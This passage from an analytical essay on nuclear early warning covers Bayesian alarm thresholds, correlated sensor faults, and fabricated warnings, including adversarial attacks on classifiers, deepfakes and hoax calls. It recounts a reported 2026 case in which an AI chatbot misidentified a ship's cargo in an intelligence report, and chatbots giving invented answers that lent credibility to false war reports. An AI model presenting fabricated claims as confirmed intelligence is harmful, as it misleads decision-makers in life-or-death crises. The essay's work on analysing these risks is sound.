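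Crews who warn troops also follow a rule called two-action release. In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions to send a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice, but doesn't need a second person. In a crisis or war, the site commander may allow single-action release. USSTRATCOM's *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004) has almost the same wording, so the rule lasted at least seven years.

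Requiring a second press prevents accidental presses, but it doesn't stop an operator who sincerely believes a false signal. Dropping the requirement probably saves only a second or two, and it removes the protection when operators are likely to be most tense. That could still be a reasonable trade for troops with a few minutes' warning, but it would be a bad one for a report that might lead to a nuclear launch. The published rule covers only regional warning.

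The threshold for strategic warning also appears to have been lower in a crisis, when NORAD could use intelligence about the enemy's intentions in place of the second sensor in its assessment. Intelligence does count under Bayes' rule, because it changes the base rate. In the invented example, however, the crisis multiplies the odds of attack by about 1,000, while a sensor alarm multiplies them by 9,900, so giving intelligence the same weight as a sensor would overstate its effect about tenfold.

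A leader could also count the crisis twice. If NORAD's "high confidence" already reflects the political situation, a president who then raises the estimate because of political tension would be using the same evidence again. With the invented numbers, this would raise the president's estimate of the chance of attack from 91 percent to 99.99 percent.

According to Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD worried that an unexplained sensor outage in a crisis might be sabotage, and it even treated the loss of a sensor to presumed hostile action as a positive sign of attack. An outage is some evidence of attack, but usually much weaker than a detection. If a sensor fails on one day in 100 for ordinary reasons and an attacker would certainly disable it first, the likelihood ratio is only 100. In the example crisis, the outage would mean about a 9 percent chance of attack, compared with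 91 percent for an alarm.

A Russian procedure quoted by Barrett and colleagues handles missing evidence better. The warning system could send a "missile attack" signal based on radar alone, but the criteria for identifying targets could then be stricter and the tracking time longer. The extra radar evidence compensates for the missing satellite data, but collecting it leaves less time to decide.

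People also move their thresholds after a bad mistake. In May 1987, the crew of the USS Stark tracked an Iraqi fighter in the Persian Gulf but did not consider it hostile. The fighter fired two missiles and killed 37 sailors. In July 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. McClelland thinks the attack on the Stark probably made commanders in the Gulf more willing to risk a false alarm. Two incidents can't prove this, but he also cites experiments in which people changed their thresholds when the consequences of the two errors changed.

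Demanding certainty increases the risk of missing a real attack. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 surprise attack on Israel to argue that planning around unambiguous warning gives policymakers a false sense of security. Those cases concern intelligence about an enemy's preparations, not sensors, but Hayes makes a similar criticism of STRATCOM, whose instruction repeatedly requires "unambiguous" information. He thinks basing decisions on that expectation is misleading because real information is usually degraded. Signal detection theory supports him, because a system that reported an attack only when the evidence was certain would have to miss some real ones.

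### How far to trust the numbers

The base rate of attack matters as much as the quality of the sensor, but nobody knows what it is. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that the probabilities "may be fuzzy" because so little evidence supports them. Standley and colleagues try to estimate a base rate from history. They multiply a 31 percent chance that exactly one interstate war starts in a given year by the 62 percent of participants that were defenders and the 46 percent of wars that involved present NATO countries, to get an 8.8 percent yearly chance of an attack on NATO.

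An 8.8 percent annual chance of war, spread evenly over the year, is about one chance in 4,100 per day. If that were the base rate for an attack, an alarm from the example sensor on an ordinary day would mean a 71 percent chance of attack instead of 1 percent. But the 8.8 percent covers wars of every size since 1816, and Standley and colleagues estimate separately how deadly a war would be, so using it as the base rate for a nuclear missile attack would be a serious mistake. The calculation does show how easily a reasonable-looking choice of historical data could make a false alarm convincing.

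Hit rates are also uncertain. Crews can measure how often they detect test missiles and space launches, but they have never had to detect a mass attack by an enemy trying to blind the sensors. McClelland describes Dutch weather forecasters who became much more accurate after a year of practice and feedback. Nuclear warning crews can get feedback on false alarms and ordinary launches, but they can practice detecting a real attack only in exercises.

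The costs are even harder to agree on. Standley and colleagues estimate the cost of inaction from deaths in past wars. This overstates the cost of waiting if the deaths would happen whether or not the country launched. Their data also contain no nuclear exchange between states, so any estimate for one extrapolates beyond the wars used to fit the curve. The estimate also depends on which curve is used. Earlier researchers fitted a power law to war deaths, in which very large wars are rare but still common enough to make the average death toll infinite. An infinite average would leave the cost ratio without a meaningful value, so Standley and colleagues chose a different curve.

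The ratio also depends on how much a leader trusts the command system to survive an attack. A leader who expects it to survive might consider a mistaken launch thousands of times worse than waiting, while one who doubts it will survive might put the ratio far lower. Both could accept the same 99 percent chance of attack and still disagree about whether to launch.

A president would probably hear a phrase like "medium or high confidence", the wording in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, rather than a percentage. That phrase could describe either how well the sensors are working or how likely an attack is. With the invented numbers, an officer on a calm day could truthfully report high confidence in a sensor whose alarm had only a 1 percent chance of being real. McClelland notes that intelligence experts have long urged analysts to give odds, because people interpret words such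 as "probable" differently. Exact odds could suggest more precision than anyone has, but a range would still distinguish the chance of an attack from confidence in the sensors.

The examples above also assume that sensors and successive looks fail independently, but they rarely do. Sunlight that causes a satellite error one minute may cause the same error the next. If the errors in any two looks have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the false-alarm rate after four looks is 7 percent instead of 0.012 percent. Even an unlimited number of looks with this correlation would be no better than two independent ones.

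Agreement between sensors is also weaker evidence of an attack when the sensors can share errors. Suppose that one in 100 of each sensor's false alarms comes from a fault that sets off both. Two alarms on the calm day would then mean a 49 percent chance of attack instead of 99 percent. A deception that corrupted both sensors could have the same effect.

Officers can also make the opposite mistake and assume that independent alarms have the same cause. Marsh suggests that if decision makers have dismissed one alarm as false, a second alarm merely supports the conclusion that the system has failed. That would be right for a repeating fault, like the faulty circuit of June 1980. But if the second alarm comes from an independent sensor, it is strong evidence of a real attack, and officers who dismiss it could miss one. Officers therefore need to know whether two alarms could have the same cause.

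## Kinds of fabricated warning and who might make them

If the same false data feed two alarms, their agreement is weak evidence that the warning is real, so officers need to know where false data could have entered. Public evidence is much better for false intelligence reports and faked speeches than for false sensor data.

| Where the false signal enters | What is false | Known public cases | Best check |
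|---|---|---|---|
| The physical scene | An object or event staged for the sensors | Many in conventional war, none known in nuclear warning | A sensor that uses different physics |
| The sensor or its classifier | The reading, or the label that software gives it | Laboratory experiments | Raw readings from another site |
| The data network | The data that reach the command posts | Accidents in nuclear warning, deliberate cases elsewhere | The sensor's own data, sent by a separate route |
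| The intelligence report | A claim about what an adversary is doing | The Chinese ship report of 2026 | The evidence behind the report |
| The public picture of a crisis | A speech, image, document or call | Many, including between India and Pakistan | Contact with the supposed source on a known line |

### Staged scenes

Armies often stage scenes for an enemy to observe. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies put dummy landing craft in eastern England to suggest an invasion near Calais. Real forces can serve the same purpose. Egypt repeatedly called up troops and sent them home during 1973, and when it prepared to attack in October, Israeli intelligence thought the preparations were another exercise.

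Decoys are a borderline case of fabricated signals because the sensor observes a real object. This section includes them because someone deploys them to mislead, unlike sunlight that happens to set off an infrared detector.

The familiar decoys in missile warfare are light objects that a missile releases alongside its warheads to confuse defenses. They can make a real attack look larger, but they can't make it look like there is an attack when nobody has launched a missile. A decoy that could do that would have to produce a hot plume that satellites detect and then objects on a matching path that radars detect, and the obvious thing that produces both is a missile.

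An unarmed missile might be the most convincing fake. Two-sensor confirmation would not expose it, because both sensors would correctly detect a missile. In March 1980 and January 1995, real rockets caused alarm even though nobody intended to deceive. Officers would have to judge such a launch by its context, including how few missiles there were and whether anyone had announced them.

Better evidence arrives at the end of a missile's flight. In War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue*, Nuño and Standley (2018) describe satellite sensors that detect the light, electromagnetic pulse and radiation of a nuclear explosion. An unarmed missile would produce none of these. They write that the chance of a false alarm is extremely low but not zero. The sensors are a good check for a leader who waits for the first detonations, but their evidence comes too late for one who wants to launch on warning.

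### Sensors and classifiers

A classifier is software that assigns a label to sensor data, such as "missile" or "not a missile". Laboratory work has shown for years that small, deliberate changes can make image classifiers fail. In 2017, a group at MIT made a plastic turtle that a well-known classifier labeled a rifle from almost every angle. The group had full access to the classifier, but an outsider would not have such access to a secret warning system. Attacks of this kind on missile warning remain conjecture, because no one is publicly known to have deceived the classifier in a working system.

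Deception aimed at warning software is becoming more relevant. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit also plans to combine data from satellites, radars and other intelligence sources and look for connections that analysts might miss. Software that removes false tracks could also remove a real one, so deceiving it could cause a missed attack as well as a false alarm.

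Agahi suggests that AI could check a warning by comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and by looking for unusual patterns in the readings that point to a faulty sensor. Both checks should work well against accidental false alarms. Reflected sunlight, for example, is unlikely to brighten and fade as a rocket plume does.

Neither works as well against data that someone has designed to look right. A deliberate fake would presumably imitate a known missile, while a real missile of a new type might match nothing on file. A mismatch is therefore a good reason for a person to look again, but not enough to dismiss a warning. Raw readings from another satellite or radar are a better test, because a deception that works on one sensor may fail on another with a different view or design.

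### Data networks

False data have entered nuclear warning networks by accident in the known cases, as with the simulated attacks of 1978 and 1979 and the faulty circuit of 1980. There is no public case of an attacker planting a false missile attack in one.

Attackers have falsified data in other systems. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, reached control computers at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that had no direct internet connection. It damaged centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. In June 2021, false tracking data showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching Russia's naval base at Sevastopol while webcams showed both ships in port at Odesa, as the naval analyst H I Sutton reported for USNI News. The tracking data came from an open system in which ships broadcast their own positions. Such a system is far easier to abuse than a military warning network, but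 the incident shows that someone was willing to invent a provocation between nuclear-armed states.

Nuño and Standley discuss hostile cyber operations, such as locking out the system's operators or activating malicious code hidden in equipment. These would mostly disrupt the system rather than fabricate a warning of attack. Nuño and Standley present them as possibilities and cite no incident.

Cryptographic signatures can prove that a message came from the expected computer and wasn't changed on the way, but not that the computer had true data. If the messages reporting the false attack of 1979 had carried signatures, the signatures would have been valid. After June 1980, SAC began comparing NORAD's messages with data straight from the sensors. This check is stronger because it bypasses the computer that might be wrong, but it works only as long as the two routes stay separate. Designers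 who combine more sources in one AI system will need to preserve that separation.

### The Chinese ship report

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated in the US military falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it.

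*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes CNN's account of the incident. A Special Operations Command analyst queried an AI chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to help write this up in the usual format for intelligence reports, which apparently made it look like conventional intelligence work.

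The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board it, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. According to the CNN excerpt in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials looked more closely at the report "only just before the planned operation". They found that AI had helped generate it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. The military then called off the interception. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

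Software and its user produced this fabricated signal by accident. No sensor reported a missile attack, and nobody is known to have tried to mislead the analyst or the chatbot.

The account depends on anonymous sources. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command, which runs US forces in the region, did not immediately comment. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), their letter also cited reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated geographic data in a strike on Minab, Iran. That would be a different kind of error, because outdated data was once accurate. IANS notes that the material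 the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction. That is possible, but American forces would first have had to board the ship, China would have had to respond with force, and the fighting would have had to become nuclear. The source who said the report almost started a war was also guessing how China would react.

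The incident is more closely connected to nuclear warning because, by Blair's account, NORAD based its confidence ratings on intelligence as well as sensor data. A false report that an adversary was preparing for war could therefore make a single sensor's false alarm more convincing. Officers reading such a report might not know if a chatbot had helped to write it.

Checking the original evidence exposed the error, but only after aircraft had taken off. Analysts could make that check easier by marking which statements in a report came from AI and attaching the evidence for them. CNN found no common standard for verifying such statements. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* describes parts of the government using different tools under different safety standards, while a Pentagon strategy from January aims to give AI models to three million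 civilian and military personnel.

### Faked leaders, documents and news

The most serious documented fake warning between nuclear-armed states required only a phone call. On 28 November 2008, during the terrorist attacks on Mumbai, someone claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, called Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened military action unless Pakistan acted against the attackers. Zardari put the air force on high alert, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008), and Reuters reported that the alert lasted 24 hours.

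The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, which broke the story, reported that senior members of the president's staff had bypassed the usual procedures because of the tension. The same caller tried to reach Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, but American officials checked the call and did not put it through. Pakistan's information minister insisted that the call to Zardari had come from a verified number at India's foreign ministry, but Mukherjee said he had made no such call. If both statements are true, checking the caller's number was not enough, and Zardari's staff should have called the ministry back.

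AI has made it much easier to imitate a leader. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025), an essay in Foreign Affairs, gives two examples of deepfakes (convincing fake recordings or images). One in 2022 showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. Another in 2023 led people to believe that Vladimir Putin had declared a full mobilization on state television.

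The fighting between India and Pakistan from 7 to 10 May 2025 produced many more. In one video, the Pakistani military's spokesman appeared to admit that Pakistan had lost two JF-17 fighters. According to *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video*, by the Indian fact-checking site Alt News, the channel News18 Bangla broadcast part of it on 8 May, and the Times of India, The Statesman and the Free Press Journal reported the admission before changing or removing their stories. Alt News noticed that the lip movements didn't match the words, and traced the pictures to a press conference in December 2024, where the same journalists sat in the same order in the same clothes. A detection tool rated the audio 99 percent likely to be AI-generated.

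The Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* describes viral deepfakes of Pakistan's prime minister admitting defeat and of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, apologizing to Pakistan. Full Fact, a British fact-checking group, found a deepfake of Donald Trump accusing India of breaking the ceasefire with a drone attack on civilians. It had over 344,000 views on Facebook. Dawn reported that Pakistani users later shared a deepfake in which India's army chief admitted losing six jets and 250 soldiers.

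Some of the most dangerous falsehoods didn't require AI. Indian television channels reported that Indian forces had crossed into Pakistan and attacked Karachi, and some said they had also invaded Islamabad. A false report of an invasion is more dangerous than a false admission of losses, because Pakistan has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first against a conventional attack. A fact-checker told the Reuters Institute that when people asked the chatbot Grok whether the reports were true, it often gave invented or outdated answers that made the reports seem more credible. A chatbot that relies on the same false posts as its users can't independently confirm them, just as two sensors with a shared fault can't independently confirm each other's readings.

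A forged Pakistani government bulletin then claimed to confirm a radiation leak in the north of the country. It was dated 13 May 2025, three days after the fighting ended. BOOM, another Indian fact-checking site, found that users on X had linked it to Kirana Hills, where Indian media claimed Pakistan had nuclear installations. An Indian air marshal had already denied striking the site. The bulletin attributed the leak to a capsule of "Indium-192", but a scientist quoted in Alt News's *Viral memo confirming radiation leak in Pakistan is fake* said that no such sealed source exists. The forger probably meant iridium-192, which is used to treat cancer and find structural damage.

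The Digital Rights Foundation's *Viral claims of radiation leak in Pakistan are false* (2025) reported that Pakistan's climate ministry denied issuing the bulletin. According to Soch Fact Check, the International Atomic Energy Agency told an Indian newspaper on 15 May, two days after the date on the forgery, that no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked. Two days is fast for an international agency, but a missile would fly between Islamabad and New Delhi in minutes.

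There is no public evidence that any of these fakes changed a nuclear decision. Many seem to have been aimed at domestic audiences, and both governments had their own sources on what their forces were doing. The Foreign Affairs essay's warning that a deepfake could convince a leader a first strike was under way is still conjecture. A leader would have good reason to doubt a video that working sensors did not corroborate. More plausibly, fakes would make leaders think an attack was likely before any alarm came. The same alarm is far more convincing in a crisis, so an ordinary false alarm could badly mislead a leader who wrongly believed a crisis was under way.

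A deepfaked launch order is less of a concern, at least in the United States, because a convincing voice would not pass the code checks that verify the president and the order.

Nuño and Standley propose broadcasting the data from nuclear detonation sensors to everyone so that false public reports can be corrected quickly. They suggest that in a crisis between India and Pakistan, this could stop people from mistaking a power failure caused by a solar storm for the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. This is a good idea if users can verify that the data are genuine. Otherwise, an open signal could be easier to imitate than an encrypted one.

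### Who would want a false warning

The clearest case of a third party trying to cause a war is the 2008 telephone hoax. A year later, investigators told Dawn that the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a Pakistani militant who made the calls from a jail in Hyderabad to heighten tension with India. He also called the head of Pakistan's army, according to Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war*. The identification depends on unnamed investigators, but the motive makes sense. A militant group has no cities or missile fields to retaliate against, and it may gain if two governments fight. Such a group is far more likely to fake a call or a video than satellite data.

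A rival state might instead want to wear out or discredit the warning system. Nuño and Standley worry that operators will hesitate to declare an emergency if they have responded to earlier false alarms without knowing that the enemy caused them. In the earlier hypothetical example, an alarm in a crisis had a 91 percent chance of being real. If a rival's fakes raised the sensor's false-alarm rate from one day in 10,000 to one in 1,000, that chance would fall to 50 percent. At one day in 100, it would fall to 9 percent, even though the sensor would detect real attacks just as reliably as before.

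The people running the system might respond by demanding more evidence. Nuño and Standley describe a related problem in nuclear detonation detection, which insiders call "the silent sensor syndrome". Software that requires several sensors to agree before it reports an explosion is more likely to miss a real one. A rival could therefore cause officers to miss an attack by making them too cautious. But this would be risky for the rival, since the defenders might believe any of the fakes, and repeated fakes would give the defenders a chance to learn how to recognize them. No public evidence shows that any state has tried this against a nuclear warning system.

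An attacker could also try to hide a real strike by supplying a harmless explanation for it. Nuño and Standley imagine an adversary persuading operators that a high-altitude nuclear explosion was a meteorite. They compare this with Pearl Harbor, where two radar operators detected at least 50 aircraft 137 miles away and checked their equipment for faults. Nobody had deceived headquarters, but it already expected something harmless and told the operators that the aircraft were friendly B-17 bombers.

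Hiding a strike would work best for a small opening attack, perhaps on satellites or command posts. An attacker could not pass off hundreds of missiles flying toward the silos as meteorites, and would instead have to make officers think that the warning system had failed. That would be easier if the system had recently produced several false alarms.

The fakes of May 2025 had a more ordinary purpose. One Indian account on X with almost 100,000 followers defended them as information warfare meant to confuse the enemy, and television channels were competing for viewers. People like this can make a nuclear war slightly more likely without wanting one. *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reports that a US Special Operations leader gave a similar warning about AI-enabled deception in August 2026. However, the false report about the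 Chinese ship had come from a Special Operations analyst, with no enemy involved.

### Reasons for doubt

Nuclear warning networks are isolated from the internet, but isolation does not fully protect them. Stuxnet reached computers with no direct internet connection, and in 2008 an infected flash drive spread malicious software to classified US military networks. Isolation also does not prevent false data from starting inside the network, as happened in 1979 and 1980. Skeptics can still reasonably argue that an outsider would struggle to get into these networks, which also use specialized equipment, and would then need to know exactly what convincing data looked like. The lack of any public case supports them, although governments would probably keep a successful intrusion secret.

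Matching infrared and radar tracks are also very hard to fake, because the timing, positions and speeds would have to be right and the fake would have to fool sensors in orbit and on the ground. This is a nearly decisive objection to the idea that someone could fabricate a warning by staging a scene or attacking individual sensors. The objection is weaker where data from both kinds of sensor pass through the same computer, because false data entered there need not fool any sensor. It also carries little weight before the radars can detect anything, because until then only the infrared track has to be convincing.

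The best reason to doubt that a state would deliberately fake a warning is that no state gains by provoking a nuclear launch against itself. Russia, for example, is very unlikely to knowingly fake a full Russian attack on the United States. But a state might still fake a warning if it expected to cause only confusion and misjudged how the other side would react. The argument also doesn't apply to militants, or to a state that makes the attack appear to come from someone else. In the 1978 accident, a false warning implicated an uninvolved country when training data on a Soviet radar showed missiles coming from China.

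## How short windows and fabricated signals reinforce each other

A shorter decision window gives officers less time to discover that a warning is false, and a rise in fabricated signals gives them more false warnings to discover. A small model shows how the two combine:

mistaken launches per year = fabricated alarms per year × share still unexposed when the window closes × chance that the leader acts on one

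Only alarms that reach a leader count. Barrett and colleagues' model of accidental war has a similar structure but is based on the record of ordinary false alarms. The numbers below are invented unless a source is named.

### The combined effect

Suppose officers take eight minutes on average to expose a fabricated alarm and have the same chance of exposing it in every minute. Barrett and colleagues' formula for unresolved alarms gives the share still unexposed after w minutes as e^(−w/8). About 54 percent of fabricated alarms would still be unexposed at the end of a five-minute window, compared with 29 percent for a ten-minute window and 2 percent for a 30-minute window.

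If a fabricated alarm reached the leader once every ten years, and the leader acted on 1 percent of those not exposed as fake before the decision window closed, a ten-minute window would lead to a mistaken launch about once in 3,500 years. Halving the window would nearly double the risk, and tripling the number of fabricated alarms would triple it. Doing both would make the risk about 5.6 times as high, or about one mistaken launch in 620 years. If the two increases simply added together, the risk would be 3.9 times as high.

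| Window | Fabricated alarms | Mistaken launches, relative to the first row | Chance that an unexposed alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Starting rate | 1 | 78% |
| 5 minutes | Starting rate | 1.9 | 65% |
| 10 minutes | Tripled | 3 | 54% |
| 5 minutes | Tripled | 5.6 | 38% |

The last column assumes that, at the starting rate, an alarm that officers haven't yet checked is as likely to be real as fabricated, which might be true in a severe crisis. Because checking removes only fakes, the alarms that remain are more likely to be real. A short window cuts checking off early, so the leader has to decide on weaker evidence.

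In this model, offsetting a tripling of fabricated alarms would take 8.8 extra minutes, which is longer than the whole seven-minute window in Blair's timeline. AI could save three minutes in that timeline by analyzing satellite data instantly, which would cut the danger by 31 percent. A 45 percent rise in fabricated alarms would cancel that benefit.

These results depend on the assumption that a fake takes eight minutes on average to expose. For ordinary alarms, Barrett and colleagues used averages of one to six minutes, with 3.5 most likely. At 3.5 minutes, only 24 percent of fakes would outlast a five-minute window and 6 percent a ten-minute one. The danger would be lower in every case, but halving the window and tripling the number of fakes would multiply it by 12.5 instead of 5.6. The average here is longer because a careful fake would probably take longer to expose than an ordinary fault.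 Several fakes arriving together could also slow the checks, because the same officers would have to investigate them all. If the average rose from eight minutes to 12 as the number of fakes tripled and the window halved, the danger would be 6.9 times as high.

In the published model, keeping both countries' missile submarines far from each other's coasts gives leaders more time to decide. If leaders would launch on a false alarm only in a crisis, this would cut the median yearly risk tenfold, from 0.3 to 0.03 percent. If they might also launch in calm periods, the risk would fall only threefold, because extra time in the model helps only with alarms that officers have not resolved during a crisis.

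### How a deceiver differs from noise

So far the model treats fabricated warnings as random errors, like those caused by glare or a failing circuit, but a deceiver can choose when to act. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, criticized a 2006 Department of Homeland Security assessment for modeling terrorists' deliberate decisions as random events. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, found related problems with a formula for ranking terrorist threats. Like the model above, that formula multiplies three terms, and it can rank risks in the wrong order if the terms are correlated.

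A deceiver who waits for a crisis creates that kind of correlation. The most likely figures in Barrett and colleagues imply that the United States and Russia would be in crisis on about one day in 850. Suppose that in calm times the window is ten minutes and the leader acts on 1 percent of unexposed alarms. Suppose also that in a crisis enemy submarines have moved closer, so the window is five minutes, and the leader acts on 20 percent. One fake timed for a crisis would then be as dangerous as about 36 fakes at random times.

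At those rates a crisis comes only about once in 50 years, so a deceiver might have to wait decades for one unless they could help cause it. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that terrorists might help cause a crisis or time an attack to coincide with one, and that their model leaves out such planning.

Noise can also be dangerous in a crisis because there is so much of it. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott concluded in *Accidental Nuclear War* (1986) that if the superpowers adopted launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. NORAD counted 255 conferences on possible threats in 1983, a rate of about 21 per 30-day crisis. If each had a 3 percent chance of outlasting the decision window, there would be a 47 percent chance that at least one did, though an unresolved conference would not have to end in a launch.

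A deceiver can also choose which attack to imitate. A fake launch from a nearby submarine would leave less time for checking than a fake launch from Russia. Some countries may also be easier to deceive than others. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that China's system for launching on warning probably does not require a second sensor to confirm an alarm. China does have radars that could confirm a satellite alarm. Richter and Tom expect China to rely on technical fixes for false alarms, because political safeguards could slow its response.

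A deceiver might also influence a leader through public information, without tampering with the warning system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (2020) points out that commanders once depended almost entirely on classified systems in a crisis, which may have shielded them from false public information. It questions whether this still holds when a president announces policy on Twitter.

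### When one deception fools both sensors

In the earlier calm-day example, agreement between two independent sensors meant a 99 percent chance of attack. If there is also a one-in-a-million daily chance of a deception that fools both sensors, the chance that the alarm is real falls to about 49 percent, as it did with a shared fault. This is because the deception is as likely as a real attack on such a day, and much more likely than two random false alarms at once. Better sensors would hardly help, since even if they made no other errors, the chance would rise only to 50 percent.

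The next table compares this with a deceiver who makes the same number of attempts overall but saves them all for crises. The chance of deception on a crisis day is then about one in 1,200, close to the one-in-1,000 chance of a real attack.

| Cause of false agreement | Chance of attack, calm day | Chance of attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 99% | Over 99.99% |
| Deceptions at random times | 49% | 99.9% |
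| The same number of deceptions, all in crises | 99% | 54% |

A deceiver who waits could therefore make agreement between sensors least reliable when leaders are most inclined to trust it. The warning system's record in calm periods would not reveal the problem.

Marsh's estimate that two independent false alarms would overlap only once in about 19,467 years also leaves out deception. For submarine missiles, her figure is about 58,400 years, because their shorter flight leaves less time for an overlap. The shorter flight does not protect against a deceiver, who can make both alarms start together. If such a deception had a one-in-a-million chance of happening each day, it would make the two alarms agree about once in 2,700 years. Marsh accepted that sabotage would make overlaps more frequent but did not estimate by how much.

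Research on adversarial hypothesis testing, which studies how to decide between two explanations when someone may have tampered with the data, has found limits on what any decision rule can achieve. *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Byzantine Sensors* (Ren, Yan and Mo, 2017) considers m sensors, n of which an attacker controls. The attacker knows the decision rule and which explanation is true, while the operator knows how many sensors are corrupt but not which ones. Repeated observations reduce errors at a rate proportional to m when no sensors are corrupt, but under the worst attack the best possible rate is proportional to m − 2n.

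With two sensors and one corrupted, that rate is zero, so more looks cannot protect the operator from error. If one sensor shows an attack and the other shows nothing, either could be the corrupted one. A rule that requires both to agree stops the attacker from faking an attack through one sensor, but it lets the attacker hide a real one by silencing that sensor. A third sensor would break the tie. If one of the two were protected against any corruption, the pair would be at least as reliable as that sensor alone. *The Internet of Things* (2018) finds the same limit in general, since an attacker who controls at least half the sensors can make the two explanations indistinguishable.

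NORAD counts intelligence as a third source. This works like a majority vote, so it could withstand one corrupted source. But if the intelligence already pointed to war, an attacker would need to corrupt only one sensor.

The mathematical assumptions are harsher than real conditions in some ways. Ren and colleagues let the attacker change a corrupted sensor's data without limit. *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (2018) describes models that limit how far the attacker can distort the data, which is closer to the problem of faking infrared and radar tracks that must match. The results for repeated looks also describe what happens over many looks, while warning crews may get only a few.

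### Third parties

Strategists call a nuclear war that a third party provokes between two nuclear states a "catalytic" war. No such war has happened. Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* traces the idea to Cold War fears that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately provoke a war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

The essay's closest real example is from 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defense minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defense ministry then said the report was fictitious. A senior official had answered a nuclear threat that nobody had made, although his reply was far less serious than a launch order.

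In one of the essay's fictional scenarios, a group deceives two rivals at once and makes each believe the other is responsible. This could be more dangerous than deceiving one side, because each side's response would be real. If one country moved its missile launchers after a false warning, the other would correctly detect the movement by satellite and might move its own. Exposing the original fake would not be enough, since both sides would now have real evidence of preparations for war. A short window makes this worse, because either side might have to react before they could compare what they knew.

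A third party could also interfere without fabricating anything. Montoya and Kemp, in War on the Rocks, note that if a warning satellite went blind, officers would have to work out whether it had malfunctioned or been disabled, either by the apparent attacker or by someone else trying to cause confusion. They would also have less time to do it.

### Disbelieving a real attack

Officers who expect fake warnings can demand more evidence, but they may then disbelieve a real attack. Suppose fake warnings triple, and a leader responds by becoming a third as likely to act on any alarm that hasn't been exposed as fake. Mistaken launches would fall back to their original rate, but the leader would also be a third as likely to launch in time if an attack were real, because officers can't tell a real alarm from a fake that hasn't been exposed.

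Ren and colleagues find a similar trade-off, in which a rule designed to withstand more corrupted sensors is often less accurate when nobody is attacking the sensors. But in their simulations with nine sensors, a rule that could withstand two corrupted ones did almost as well in normal conditions as a rule with no protection. A warning system with only two kinds of sensor has much less room to add protection without losing accuracy.

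An attacker could exploit the caution by making a real attack look like one more fake. *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (2019) models a similar attacker, who chooses data that will make the defender think they came from a harmless source. Earlier false alarms would help the attacker, although the evidence that people stop responding to repeated alarms comes from other fields. The American Council on Science and Health cites a finding of 197 alarms a day per intensive-care patient and describes the resulting "alarm fatigue" among hospital staff. Nuclear officers see far fewer serious alarms, so the comparison is loose.

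A rival that knew a country's leaders doubted their warnings might be tempted to strike. Its gain would depend on how many weapons the country could use only by launching on warning. Against the United States, the rival could destroy some of the silo missiles, but it would still face the submarines and the surviving silo missiles. The temptation would be greater against a country with few weapons that could survive an attack, or with a command system that one strike could destroy.

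Deterrence theory partly supports this worry. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) model a defender who sees only an uncertain signal of who attacked and wants to punish only the guilty party. Reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence, but they show that pursuing too much certainty about the attacker can weaken it. They had cyberattacks in mind, where the attacker is often hard to identify. A large missile attack from known silos is much easier to attribute, so the result applies more to submarine-launched missiles, cruise missiles or attacks on satellites.

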